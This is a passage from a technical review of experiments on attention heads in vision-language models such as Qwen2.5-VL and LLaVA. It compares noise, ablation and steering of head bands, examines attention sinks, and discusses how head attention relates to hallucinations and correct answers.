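This would be very hard to explain if the noise covered the attention from the question to the image. From layer 1 onwards, the question tokens would have received little more than an average of the whole image, and a model cannot read a particular word from an average of hundreds of patches. Layer 0 would have had to copy almost everything the answer required. If the noise also covered attention between words, the model could hardly have understood the question.

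The likely explanation is that, in Qwen, the noise replaced only the attention scores between image patches and did not change the question tokens' scores. If so, the experiment shows that attention between patches is largely redundant, which is a much weaker claim than that the model does not need attention to the image.

It would also weaken the link between a head's rank and the effect of replacing it. The ranking measures where a head attends from the last position, but the edit would change what the head does at the image positions, which come before the question. A head that attends to text from the last position may do something quite different at the image positions.

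LLaVA-OneVision does not fit this explanation. Its language model has the same number of layers and heads as Qwen's, and the noise affects only the last seven layers, which contain a quarter of the heads. By those layers, the question tokens would already hold much of what they needed, so disrupting only the attention between patches should have had a smaller effect. The fall to 30.14% suggests that the noise reached attention from the text positions, including the last one, where the model produces its answer.

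The layer results raise the same difficulty. In LLaVA-1.5, adding noise to 60% of the heads in layers 2 to 7 lowers performance by 12 points. In Qwen, adding noise to every head in those layers and 21 other layers lowers it by only 3.4. Either the models differ greatly or the noise did not reach the same attention scores in each. For example, an error in locating the visual tokens in the prompt would add noise to text in one model but not in another. Until someone checks which attention scores changed, comparing bands within a model is safer than comparing models.

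### Exceptions among the Qwen variants

Xi and colleagues repeated the test on eight other models with the Qwen2.5-VL architecture, always altering layers 1 to 27. Seven gave usable results, shown here as percentages.

| Model | Band 0.0–0.3 | Band 0.3–0.6 | Band 0.6–0.9 | Band 0.2–0.8 | All heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 79.1 |
| CoF-7B, reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 61.3 | 46.1 |
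| CoF-7B, supervised training | 55.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 59.5 | 41.5 |
| Orsta-7B | 53.7 | 60.4 | 59.9 | 30.9 | 8.7 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 53.1 | 62.3 | 62.7 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| MM-Eureka-32B | 72.7 | 70.6 | 67.6 | 45.7 | 16.1 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 49.9 | 24.8 | 8.6 |

Four of the 7B models show the earlier pattern again, in which the lowest band is worst and the other two are nearly equal. In the 32B base model, all three bands are within 0.2 points of each other, perhaps because many layers after the noise are intact.

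MM-Eureka-32B and Ocean-R1 show the opposite pattern. Their accuracy is highest when the noise is in the lowest band and falls as the noise moves up the ranking. Ocean-R1 loses 14 points between the first band and the third, far too much for sampling error. If the lowest band holds text heads, these two models depend most on the learned scores of their more visual heads, as expected if those heads matter for grounding. The table doesn't report accuracy without noise, so it doesn't show whether noise in the lowest band helped these models or only did the least harm.

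MM-Eureka, Ocean-R1 and Orsta write out their reasoning before answering, which may help explain the exceptions. The ranking can place heads that attend to generated text near the visual end. If the researchers updated the ranking while the model was writing, noise in the upper bands would have disturbed heads that keep track of the reasoning. But MM-Eureka-7B and Orsta show the usual pattern, so this can be only part of the explanation.

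With every head replaced, the models that write out their reasoning score between 8.6% and 16.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had lost only visual information would still pick an option and match the guessing rate, so these models must often have failed to produce an answer the scoring program could read. The eighth model, Reverse, scores below 1% in every band, probably for the same reason. These low scores are better evidence of general damage to the models than of lost visual information.

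Xi and colleagues did not test random bands, the control that Kadir and Sonntag recommend. The three equal-width bands do control for layer and number of heads, so in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the lowest band clearly differs from the other two. But without random bands, it is unclear how often an arbitrary 30% of the heads would do as well as the middle band. If random sets usually did, the middle band would not be special, and the finding would be only that one end of the ranking contains a sensitive group of heads.

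### Which end is visual?

The interpretation of each band also depends on the order of the ranking. Xi and colleagues place the text heads first when they discuss their results, but their description of the method suggests that the most visual heads come first.

| | Text heads first | Visual heads first |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in 0.0–0.3 | The least visual | The most visual |
| Heads in 0.6–0.9 | Fairly visual | Mainly text |
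| Heads never tested alone | The most visual tenth | The least visual tenth |
| Where Qwen2.5-VL-7B is most sensitive | Text heads | Visual heads |

If the ranking put the most visual heads first, the same numbers would support nearly the opposite conclusion. LLaVA-OneVision loses 19.5 points when the lowest band is perturbed, which would then be evidence that it relies heavily on the learned scores of its most visual heads. The redundant heads would be those in the middle and towards the text end. The two exceptional models, by contrast, would tolerate noise best in their most visual heads.

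The default bands do not settle whether the visual heads come first in the ranking. The band 0.2–0.8 is centred on the middle, so it is consistent with either order. The band 0.3–0.6 lies slightly towards the low end, so it is slightly more visual than average only if the visual heads come first. That order fits the description of the method a little better.

The accuracies on individual datasets also hint that the ranking puts the most visual heads first, in the lowest band. Reading text in an image requires precise selection of patches, so noise in these heads should harm it severely. Compared with noise in the middle band, noise in the lowest band lowers accuracy most on a text-reading dataset in two of the three models: by 8.6 points on OCR-VQA in Qwen and by 35.1 on TextVQA in LLaVA-OneVision. Noise in the 0.6–0.9 band does no such harm. But Qwen loses only 2.3 points on TextVQA, and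 it does worse on all 20 datasets, which could mean that the noise disrupted its processing of language.

The ranking still probably starts with the text heads, because the discussion of the results implies that order and the standard sorting functions in NumPy and PyTorch produce it by default. Checking either the line of code that sorts the heads or the average visual attention mass of each band would settle the question.

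## What happens when the highest-ranked heads are removed or redirected

Adding noise to 227 heads from the middle of the ranking hardly changed how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered multiple-choice questions. In the same model, Park and colleagues switched off only 20 heads from the top of a different ranking, and its accuracy at locating described objects fell from 86.2% to 7.5%. Other studies of top-ranked heads also report large losses. The two kinds of experiment differ in the number of heads, the score, the task and the perturbation, any of which could explain the gap.

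### Early heads and late heads

Bi and colleagues ran one of the first tests of this kind, in 2024. They ranked heads by a score that combines attention to the image with how concentrated a head's attention is:

$$\text{score}_h = m_h\,\bigl(1 + C_h\, f(\ell)\bigr), \qquad f(\ell) = \frac{k}{\ell + \epsilon} + a\,e^{-b\ell}.$$

Here $m_h$ is the visual attention mass, $C_h$ rises as the attention becomes more concentrated, and $k$, $a$, $b$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. The factor $f(\ell)$ shrinks with depth, so the score favours heads in the lowest layers. For each third of the layers, the researchers removed either the top 20 heads or 20 random heads. They report the following losses for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percentage points.

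| Heads removed | MMBench | POPE | QBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early, top 20 | 24.43 | 28.21 | 20.86 |
| Early, random 20 | 3.30 | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| Middle, top 20 | 11.86 | 15.34 | 10.39 |
| Middle, random 20 | 1.98 | 2.91 | 2.15 |
| Late, top 20 | 6.56 | 7.21 | 5.14 |
| Late, random 20 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.50 |

Perturbing the top-ranked early heads did about four times as much damage as perturbing the top-ranked late heads. Perturbing the top-ranked late heads still did at least three times as much damage as perturbing random late heads, so the ranking identifies heads that matter at every depth.

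Only some of this damage comes from losing the image. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that couldn't see the image would still get about half right. In a second test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the top 20 early heads left POPE accuracy at 55.8%, close to guessing. Removing the top 30 left it at 29.7%, and removing 100 of the lower-ranked early heads left it at 11.5%. Scores that far below 50% mean that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

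Depth may also inflate the gap between top and random heads. Because the score favours the lowest layers, the top 20 early heads could sit mostly in the first few layers, while the random 20 come from the whole third. The exact losses also need some caution, because the results for LLaVA-1.5 in one of the paper's tables nearly match those for LLaVA-1.6 in the other, which suggests swapped labels. A swap would not affect the order of early, middle and late heads, which is the same for both models.

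### Heads that locate objects

Without removing any heads, Kang and colleagues smoothed the attention maps of three localisation heads, added them together, kept the strongest cells and drew a box around them. On RefCOCO, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half of the area the two cover together. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method gave a correct box for 86.5% of the validation examples, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a model trained specifically to write out such boxes.

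The score depended heavily on how the heads were chosen. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads chosen for both high visual mass and compact attention scored 87.2%, compared with 23.9% for three chosen for visual mass alone and 31.3% for three chosen for compactness alone.

These results show that an outside program can read an object's location from three heads, but not that the model itself uses those heads.

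Park and colleagues tested whether models that write box coordinates as text rely on the top-ranked heads, the visual retrieval heads, by setting the whole output of those heads to zero. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO.

| Model | Intact | Top 5 removed | Top 10 removed | Top 20 removed | Random 20 removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 91.1 |
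| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 | 88.9 |

Twenty heads are 2.6% of the total in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and 1.7% in the other two. In seven further models, removing the top 20 left between 5.0% and 21.4%. The damaged models almost always wrote a valid box in the wrong place, which suggests they had lost visual information rather than broken down generally. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that removing 50 vision heads also made captions rely on generic phrases.

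Qwen2.5-VL-7B collapses somewhere between the removal of five heads and ten. The remaining heads may have compensated until too few were left, or one of the heads ranked sixth to tenth may be indispensable. Removing only those five would distinguish these explanations. The order within the top group is also a poor guide to importance. When Park and colleagues ranked the heads by attention from the prompt tokens instead of the output tokens, removing the top five lowered accuracy to 56.1%, a far bigger loss than removing the top five in their preferred ranking caused.

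In all four models, removing the visual retrieval heads caused a larger drop than removing heads selected in earlier studies, including the localisation heads and heads specialised in reading text from images. So good localisation maps are not enough to identify the heads a model needs most for this task.

### Documents, videos and the bottom of the ranking

Removing top-ranked heads also causes large losses when the relevant image is one of many. Li and colleagues removed image-retrieval heads from Qwen3-VL-8B. After they removed the top 1%, about 12 heads, the model still found much of the hidden evidence. Removing the top 5%, or 58 heads, caused severe failures at every prompt length and evidence position. Removing the top 10%, about 115 heads, made the output so repetitive that the researchers chose 5% for their main tests.

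On questions about long documents, removing all the heads that ranked in the top 5% on any of four retrieval tasks cut accuracy from 48.2% to 5.7% on MMLongBench-Doc and from 71.2% to 8.9% on SlideVQA, a set of questions about slide decks. Removing random heads also lowered accuracy, to 32.2% and 52.6% respectively. These drops are 38% and 30% as large as those from removing the selected heads, so a substantial part of the loss could be general damage from removing heads. On RefCOCO, by contrast, removing random heads from Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no effect.

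The same heads matter for reasoning. Across four benchmarks of mathematical and university-level questions with images, removing them lowered scores by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 when it reasoned step by step. Longer answers may require the model to refer back to the image more often, but they also give a damaged model more chances to make mistakes.

In *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by the attention that question tokens send to the relevant visual tokens, and called the highest-ranked ones context-aware retrieval (CoRe) heads. Removing the top five lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B on long documents from about 45.3% to 27.0%, and that of LLaVA-OneVision from 16.4% to 10.6%. Removing the top 30 lowered both below 7%. Removing the same number of lowest-ranked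 heads had little effect, less than removing random heads. Qwen3-VL-4B has 1,152 heads, so five are 0.4% and 30 are 2.6%, not the top 5% that the paper's summary describes.

The finding that the lowest-ranked heads can be disrupted without harm seems to conflict with Xi and colleagues, who found the 0.0–0.3 band the most sensitive in several models and described it as the text end of the ranking. But the two sets of heads differ greatly in size. The lowest 30 heads of a whole model could all be idle heads that attend to the first token, while 30% of the heads in nearly every layer would also include many that process the question. Nobody has checked this directly. The conflict also disappears if Xi and colleagues' ranking actually starts with the most visual heads.

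Sun and colleagues also ran a test that resembles perturbing a very wide band of heads. To process long videos faster, they let only the top CoRe heads attend to the whole prompt and restricted all other heads to a sliding window of nearby tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on MLVU, a benchmark of questions about long videos.

| Heads with full attention | All questions | Questions about plot |
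|---|---:|---:|
| All 1,152 | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| 100 (8.7%) | 65.6 | 74.0 |
| 50 (4.3%) | 64.8 | 74.4 |
| 20 (1.7%) | 62.8 | 67.3 |

When 20 heads kept full attention and the other 98% lost direct access to most of the video, overall accuracy fell by only three points. This is good evidence that a few heads can handle most of the long-range retrieval, but weaker evidence that these particular heads are special, because the published comparison doesn't include a version in which 20 random heads keep full attention. Information can also travel far through sliding windows, because each layer can carry it one window further.

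### Redirecting attention

Gandikota and Bau redirected their gaze heads to a different part of the image instead of disabling them. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B 500 new six-panel comic strips, asked for the main action, and steered the heads to each panel in turn. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. Steering 100 gaze heads produced an answer about the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

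They repeated the test with two earlier selections, one of localisation heads and one of heads whose total attention to the image is unusually high for their layer. The random heads come from layers 20 to 35.

| Heads steered | Gaze heads | High image attention | Localisation heads | Random heads |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
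| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

The choice of score matters most for small sets of heads. Ten heads with high total image attention redirect answers no better than random heads, but 100 of them reach 69.0%. This selection resembles the ranking of Xi and colleagues, since both compare heads within a layer by their total attention to the image. Such a ranking can evidently find useful heads, although the few at the very top are unreliable.

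Steering too many heads is counterproductive. Steering at full strength also stops a head from attending to the text. When Gandikota and Bau steered all 1,152 heads, only 0.9% of the answers matched the chosen panel, and most of the rest were nonsense.

A gentler boost to the gaze heads had a smaller effect. Adding 1 to the attention scores of the chosen panel and subtracting 1 from those of the others raises the chosen panel's weight relative to the other panels by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. This led 33.2% of answers to describe the chosen panel, compared with 79.8% when the researchers used 10 instead of 1. But adding 10 also multiplies the panel's weight relative to the text by about 22,000, so a head that normally gives the panel a hundredth of its attention gives it over 99%. The researchers tested no strength between 1 and 10, so it is unclear how well boosting works while the heads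 can still attend to the question.

The weakness of random heads depends partly on where they come from. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the lower half of the gaze ranking without restricting the layers, steering them succeeded in 38.6% of cases. These heads do not normally track the panel in question, but they can still pass on its content when forced to attend to it. (A single random draw is a weak control in any case.)

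Being able to steer a model through certain heads doesn't show that the model needs them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested 32 gaze heads in a task about naming shapes. In one test, the researchers blocked the image everywhere except at the token for a shape and at a later colon, where only the gaze heads could attend to it. The model still answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads had this access instead, so the gaze heads were nearly sufficient. In another test, the researchers blocked only the gaze heads' access to the image at the colon, and 88.2% of the answers were preserved. Only 2.6% were preserved when they also blocked the tokens between the shape and the colon, which had provided a second route for the same information.

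LLaVA models show the opposite combination, in which a model can depend on a few heads to locate objects while steering barely controls what it describes. Steering worked in at most 39.0% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-13B, even though three localisation heads in that model gave the right box 87.2% of the time. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, steering success reached 35.3%, compared with 26.7% for random heads. But when Park and colleagues removed 20 visual retrieval heads from a related model, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 85.8% to 5.0%.

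Resolution may be part of the reason. In a picture 336 pixels wide that shows all six panels, each panel is only 56 pixels, or four patches, wide. Gandikota and Bau suggest instead that gaze heads develop only if training also updates the image encoder, and they count LLaVA-NeXT among the models with a frozen encoder. But Bi and colleagues list the same family, under its other name LLaVA-1.6, as fully trained.

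### Why disturbing a whole band can do less harm

The two kinds of experiment can be compared head by head for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 20 visual retrieval heads for RefCOCO all lie in layers 14 to 19, with seven in layer 19 and six in layer 16. Xi and colleagues altered layers 1 to 27, and their three equal bands left out only two heads in each layer, so at least ten of the 20 must have been in one of those bands. When Xi and colleagues replaced the scores of every head in these layers, including all 20 visual retrieval heads, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points.

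The size of the sets cannot explain this. Performance does depend heavily on a few heads. The results with CoRe heads show this, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which ranked heads by their measured causal effect, found that removing a large fraction of the unimportant ones lowered localisation accuracy only slightly. Altering a wide band can therefore be harmless if the band misses the important heads. This may have happened in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Xi and colleagues altered layers 18 to 23 while the two best localisation heads are in layer 14. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the wider set contained the important heads, and performance still fell less.

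A difference in scores can't explain it either, although tests show that the choice of score has a large effect. Ranking heads by visual mass alone gave poor boxes in LLaVA-1.5-13B and poor steering with ten heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Even attention to the right image is an imperfect criterion. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models prompts with several images. It ranked heads by how much they attend to the image that the question concerns (pointer heads) and by how well a small trained network can identify that image from their outputs (writer heads). Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads in each ranking were in both.

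They then switched off up to 30 heads at a time while the model processed the end of the question. Switching off heads in both rankings caused the most consistent losses. The effect was weaker for heads that only pointed, and switching off heads that only wrote did little more harm than switching off random ones. A band based on attention will therefore contain many heads that attend to the image without contributing much, which helps explain why perturbing different bands can have similar effects. The ranking doesn't matter when every head is perturbed.

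The task accounts for part of the gap. Park, Choi and colleagues tested this directly by removing the 20 visual retrieval heads and running the models on seven benchmarks of ordinary questions about images, several of them multiple-choice. The table shows the changes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percentage points.

| Benchmark | 20 visual retrieval heads removed | 20 random heads removed |
|---|---:|---:|
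| RefCOCO (writing a box) | −78.7 | −0.1 |
| Spatial457 (properties of an object) | −32.2 | −1.0 |
| VAW (attributes) | −23.3 | −0.1 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | −22.4 | +0.2 |
| CV-Bench (vision-centred questions) | −21.8 | −3.2 |
| SpatialRGPT (sizes of objects) | −14.3 | +3.4 |
| MMStar (general questions) | −10.4 | −1.5 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | −9.8 | +0.5 |

The model lost an average of 19.2 points on the seven question benchmarks, about a quarter of what it lost on RefCOCO. Guessing explains some of the difference, because a random choice among MMStar's four options is right a quarter of the time, while a random box is almost never right. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the model lost about a third of its accuracy on MMStar and nine tenths on RefCOCO. The model can also answer some questions using language habits and a general impression of the scene, but it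 can't get a box's coordinates from them.

Even so, a loss of 10 to 32 points is much larger than the 3.4 points by which noise in every head lowered the score on VMC-Bench. MathVista offers a closer comparison, because noise in the middle band lowered this model's score there by only 0.4 points. The multiple-choice format reduces the loss, but the model still depends on these heads.

That leaves the perturbation. Zeroing a head's output removes everything the head contributes, while noise may only distort what it copies from the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the noise may not even have reached the attention from the question to the image.

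Both explanations remain conjecture because none of these studies applied noise and removal to the same heads and compared the results. An experimenter could do this with the 20 visual retrieval heads, adding noise first to the scores between patches and then to the scores from the text to the image. If a blurred summary is enough for most questions, noise in the text-to-image scores should ruin the boxes on RefCOCO but leave many multiple-choice answers unchanged. If the model also needs these heads to select the right patches for ordinary questions, accuracy should drop about as much as when the heads are switched off.

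## Why attention to the image is not the same as using it

When Gandikota and Bau steered the ten heads of Qwen3-VL-8B with unusually high image attention, the answers changed no more than when they steered random heads. A head can attend to the image without affecting the answer if it attends to patches that carry almost no information, copies content irrelevant to the question, or copies content that other heads also supply. A head can also pass on image information while attending only to text.

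### Attention to nearly empty patches

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a few image patches draw heavy attention from every word, whether "knife" or "cup". In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call these patches visual attention sinks and report that most are in the background. These sinks resemble the first token of the prompt, which often receives attention from idle heads.

A sink is recognisable from its vector in the residual stream, without any reference to attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, sinks have extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two dimensions in which the first token is extreme. For a vector $x$ with $D$ entries, the researchers compute

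$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

and count the token as a sink if $\phi(x) \ge 20$. With 4,096 entries, this means that a single entry accounts for at least $20^2/4096 \approx 10\%$ of the vector's squared length, about 400 times the average entry's share.

Blocking the text tokens' attention to the visual sinks barely changed the model's performance, while blocking their attention to the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. Sinks also added much less to text positions than other visual tokens did, as measured by the vector length $\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$, despite their large attention weights.

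The length measurement is the stronger evidence, because removing a few patches often has little effect, whatever they contain. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig replaced visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B with an average image vector. Replacing the 1% of tokens that had unusually large vectors, a group related to the sinks, left localization accuracy at 35.1%, compared with 35.3% before. But replacing a random 1% did no harm either, and replacing a random 8% lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Replacing the tokens that covered the object, also about 8%, reduced accuracy to 5.9%.

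Sinks can distort a ranking by visual attention mass. Suppose one head puts 0.60 of its attention on the image, of which 0.50 goes to sinks, and another puts 0.30 on the image, of which 0.03 goes to sinks. The first head has twice the visual mass, but the second gives 0.27 to patches with content and the first only 0.10. Kang and colleagues correct for this with the visual non-sink ratio,

$$r_h = \frac{\sum_{j \in V \setminus S} A^h_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in V} A^h_{ij}},$$

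where $S$ is the set of sinks. They discard heads with a visual mass below 0.2, then keep those whose ratio exceeds a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the type of task.

In the heads they kept, they moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including text sinks such as the first token, to the other visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. Attention to sinks therefore isn't simply wasted. A head that attends to a nearly empty vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which may be the right output for that head on many prompts.

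*Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "sink" differently and gives the opposite advice. It counts a patch as a sink for a head if the image tokens give that patch an average weight above 0.0015. A head is a "dense vision sink head" if at least 15% of the 576 patches qualify. Most such heads are in the first two layers. In captions of 5,000 photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B had more of these heads when it named objects in the picture than when it hallucinated objects that were not there. The researchers copied the attention pattern of the densest head to every head in its layer and reported fewer hallucinations.

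Their definition doesn't depend on whether a patch is empty. If each patch spread its attention evenly over everything before it, more than a third of the patches would pass the threshold, so a dense head may simply attend to the whole image. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the results on nearly empty patches, but it does mean that discarding every head labelled "sink-heavy" could remove useful heads.

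Kan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAR*, found that sinks were harmful. They were investigating why a model's final layers often do worse than its intermediate ones, and they attribute the decline to heads that focus on backgrounds with little meaning. They report that thinning out those heads improved performance on 20 benchmarks. Both results could hold if broad attention helps in the first layers and attention to empty backgrounds hurts near the output.

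### What a head writes

A head's value matrix and output projection determine what it adds to the residual stream, even when it attends to patches full of content. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image is consistently high across the middle layers, but these layers contribute to the correct word in two different ways, according to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

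Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, estimate how much the image part of a head's output affects the answer. They split the output exactly into a sum over visual tokens and a sum over text tokens. If $g$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the head's output, the estimated effect of the image part is

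$$\hat\Delta_h = \sum_{j \in V} A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(g \cdot W_O v_j\bigr).$$

Each patch's attention weight is multiplied by how far the patch's content pushes towards the answer, which can be a negative number.

For example, two heads, A and B, might attend to a red kettle and the stove behind it. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector has two entries. The first is its effect on the score of "red" relative to "green", and the second is content that doesn't affect this choice, such as texture.

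| Head | Patch | Attention | Vector at full attention | Vector added |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Kettle | 0.50 | (0.4, 2.0) | (0.20, 1.00) |
| A | Stove | 0.30 | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.15, 0.30) |
| B | Kettle | 0.15 | (3.0, 1.0) | (0.45, 0.15) |
| B | Stove | 0.05 | (−1.0, 0.0) | (−0.05, 0.00) |

Head A has a visual mass of 0.80 and adds (0.05, 1.30) in total. Head B has a visual mass of 0.20 and adds (0.40, 0.15). So B contributes eight times as much to the correct answer (0.40 against 0.05) with a quarter of the attention to the image. The length of the output wouldn't reveal this, since A's vector has length 1.30 and B's only 0.43. Length can identify a head that adds almost nothing, but not one with a large output that mostly encodes texture when the question is about colour.

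Cheng and colleagues prove that no score based on attention weights alone can determine whether a head helps or harms. Their argument is that reversing every value vector would turn a helpful head into a harmful one without changing the attention weights.

Attention carries some information about the size of the effect. On a subset of POPE, the researchers found a rank correlation of 0.58 between visual attention mass and the absolute value of $\hat\Delta_h$. Some correlation is expected, because a head that barely attends to the image can't have a large image part.

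Attention to the image did not predict the direction of the effect. The estimated effect was negative in 50.3% of all cases, and in 51.5% of the cases with the top 10% of visual mass. Cheng and colleagues treat the negative cases as ones where visual content works against the model's decision. But for yes-or-no questions their score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and "no" is the correct answer to about half of POPE's questions. A head that correctly signals that an object is missing would have a negative effect, so these percentages are not evidence that the image misleads the model half the time.

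They also point out that visual mass can rise without any change in the scores of the visual tokens. If the exponentiated scores add up to 1 for the image and 9 for the text, the head gives the image 0.1 of its attention. If the text's total then falls to 1, the image gets 0.5. The visual tokens match the head's query no better than before, but their contribution to its output is five times as large.

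### Image content that has moved into the text

Once an early head has copied the kettle's colour to a text token, a later head can pass it on with a visual mass of zero. To find the layers where this transfer happens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object's patches, in four layers at a time. In the LLaVA-1.5 models, this did serious damage in the early and middle layers and very little in the later ones. In InternVL-3.5, the middle and later layers mattered most. A high visual mass in a late layer of LLaVA-1.5 may therefore belong to a head that attends to an object after earlier layers have copied the relevant information from its patches.

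In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues looked for the text tokens that receive the image content. They asked ten models to name the main object in a picture and blocked the flow of image information to one text token at a time. The tokens that mattered were the last few in the prompt, which belong to the label that marks the start of the model's turn and the colon after it. Hardly any image information went to the words of the question. When the researchers kept only the most important heads and let image information reach only these last tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's logit for the correct answer was 97.7% of its value with the same heads and no blocking. For the other models, it was between 82% and 99%.

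Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that image information in LLaVA models passes mainly through the question. The difference may come from the questions used. "What is the main object in the image?" has no word like "kettle" that a head could attach a colour to, so the image information may go straight to the end of the prompt. If so, the heads that carry image information between text tokens will differ between kinds of question.

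Masking the image from heads that attend only to text would have no effect, but zeroing their output could remove the answer. Comparing these two perturbations on the same band would help show whether its heads extract information from the image or relay information already extracted.

### Several heads with the same content

When Kim and colleagues cut single heads off from the image by replacing the image's keys and values with averages from 100 other images, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit in 80% of cases. Each head's contribution may have been small, or redundancy and self-repair may have hidden it.

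To separate these possibilities, the researchers found the smallest set of heads that preserved 80% of the logit when all others were cut off, and the smallest set whose removal left less than 20%. If any one of three heads can supply the kettle's colour, the first set needs only one of them, while the second needs all three. The second set was much larger, and the difference grew with model size. Redundancy would produce this pattern. The heads sufficient for an answer can therefore be a small fraction of those an experimenter must disable to prevent it.

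### Attention and correct answers

Several studies from 2026 found little evidence that vision-language models attend less to the image when they hallucinate. We would expect this drop if visual attention measured use of the image. It was a common assumption behind attempts to reduce hallucinations, many of which simply increased attention to the image.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that visual attention in the middle and late layers was equally strong for real and hallucinated objects. They then used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector directly into word probabilities, to see what the attended patches contained. When a model correctly named a suitcase, the patches it attended to yielded fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it named an object that wasn't there, the attended patches, perhaps a blurry area of ground, did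 not yield the object's name.

Masking those patches removed some of the hallucinations, so in those cases the model had apparently mistaken the patches for the object. Other hallucinations persisted, and the attention moved to a different region. There the model probably expected the object from context, like a fork next to a plate, and attended to wherever the object might plausibly be, so its answer did not come from the region it attended to.

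A model can also attend to the right place and answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers gave more attention to the relevant region than to other parts of the image whether or not the answer was correct. Highlighting that region for the model improved accuracy in four model families, so at least some errors came from failing to use evidence the model had already located. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered details in pictures of three-legged animals and modified flags but miscounted them. The proposed explanation is that memorised knowledge, such as the usual number of legs, overrode what was in the picture.

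Total attention isn't much better as a warning sign. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, found no statistically significant drop in visual attention mass for hallucinated outputs, and the two distributions largely overlapped. They had more success with a score that multiplies a head's attention to the system prompt by the entropy of its attention over the image. After weighting the heads by their estimated causal contribution, they could distinguish hallucinated from faithful outputs with an AUC of 0.818. (The AUC is the chance that a random hallucinated example scores higher than a random faithful one, so 0.5 means no information.)

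*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined each head separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. More attention to the image was associated with hallucination in some heads and with faithful answers in others. The overall direction of the association reversed between yes-or-no questions and free captions of the same kind of photograph. When a band combines such heads, opposite differences can cancel, so its average attention can be the same for right and wrong answers even if each head's attention differs between them.

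Attention patterns were still informative when the researchers compared each head with its own normal behaviour. They recorded how each head usually divides its attention among the system prompt, image, user's text and generated text, then gave all the heads' deviations to a linear classifier. The classifier detected hallucinations with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.985. Averaging the heads within each layer made detection worse. So attention can help predict an error, but this requires knowing which head changed and how, and a ranking by average visual mass omits that information. A successful prediction also doesn't show that the changed heads caused the error.

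Xi and colleagues linked correct answers to attention between image patches, not attention from the text to the image, so their finding doesn't contradict these results.

### Ranking heads by their effect

An alternative is to rank heads by what happens to the answer when an experimenter changes them. Head attribution, the method of Kim and colleagues, cuts off a random 75% of the heads from the image, records the logit of the correct answer and repeats this 10,000 times for each image. If $x_h$ is 1 when head $h$ is intact and 0 when it is cut off, the method fits

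$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h,$$

where $\pi$ is the logit on a scale from 0, with all heads cut off, to 1, with all intact. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the head's estimated contribution. This simple sum explained between 77% and 92% of the variance across the ten models.

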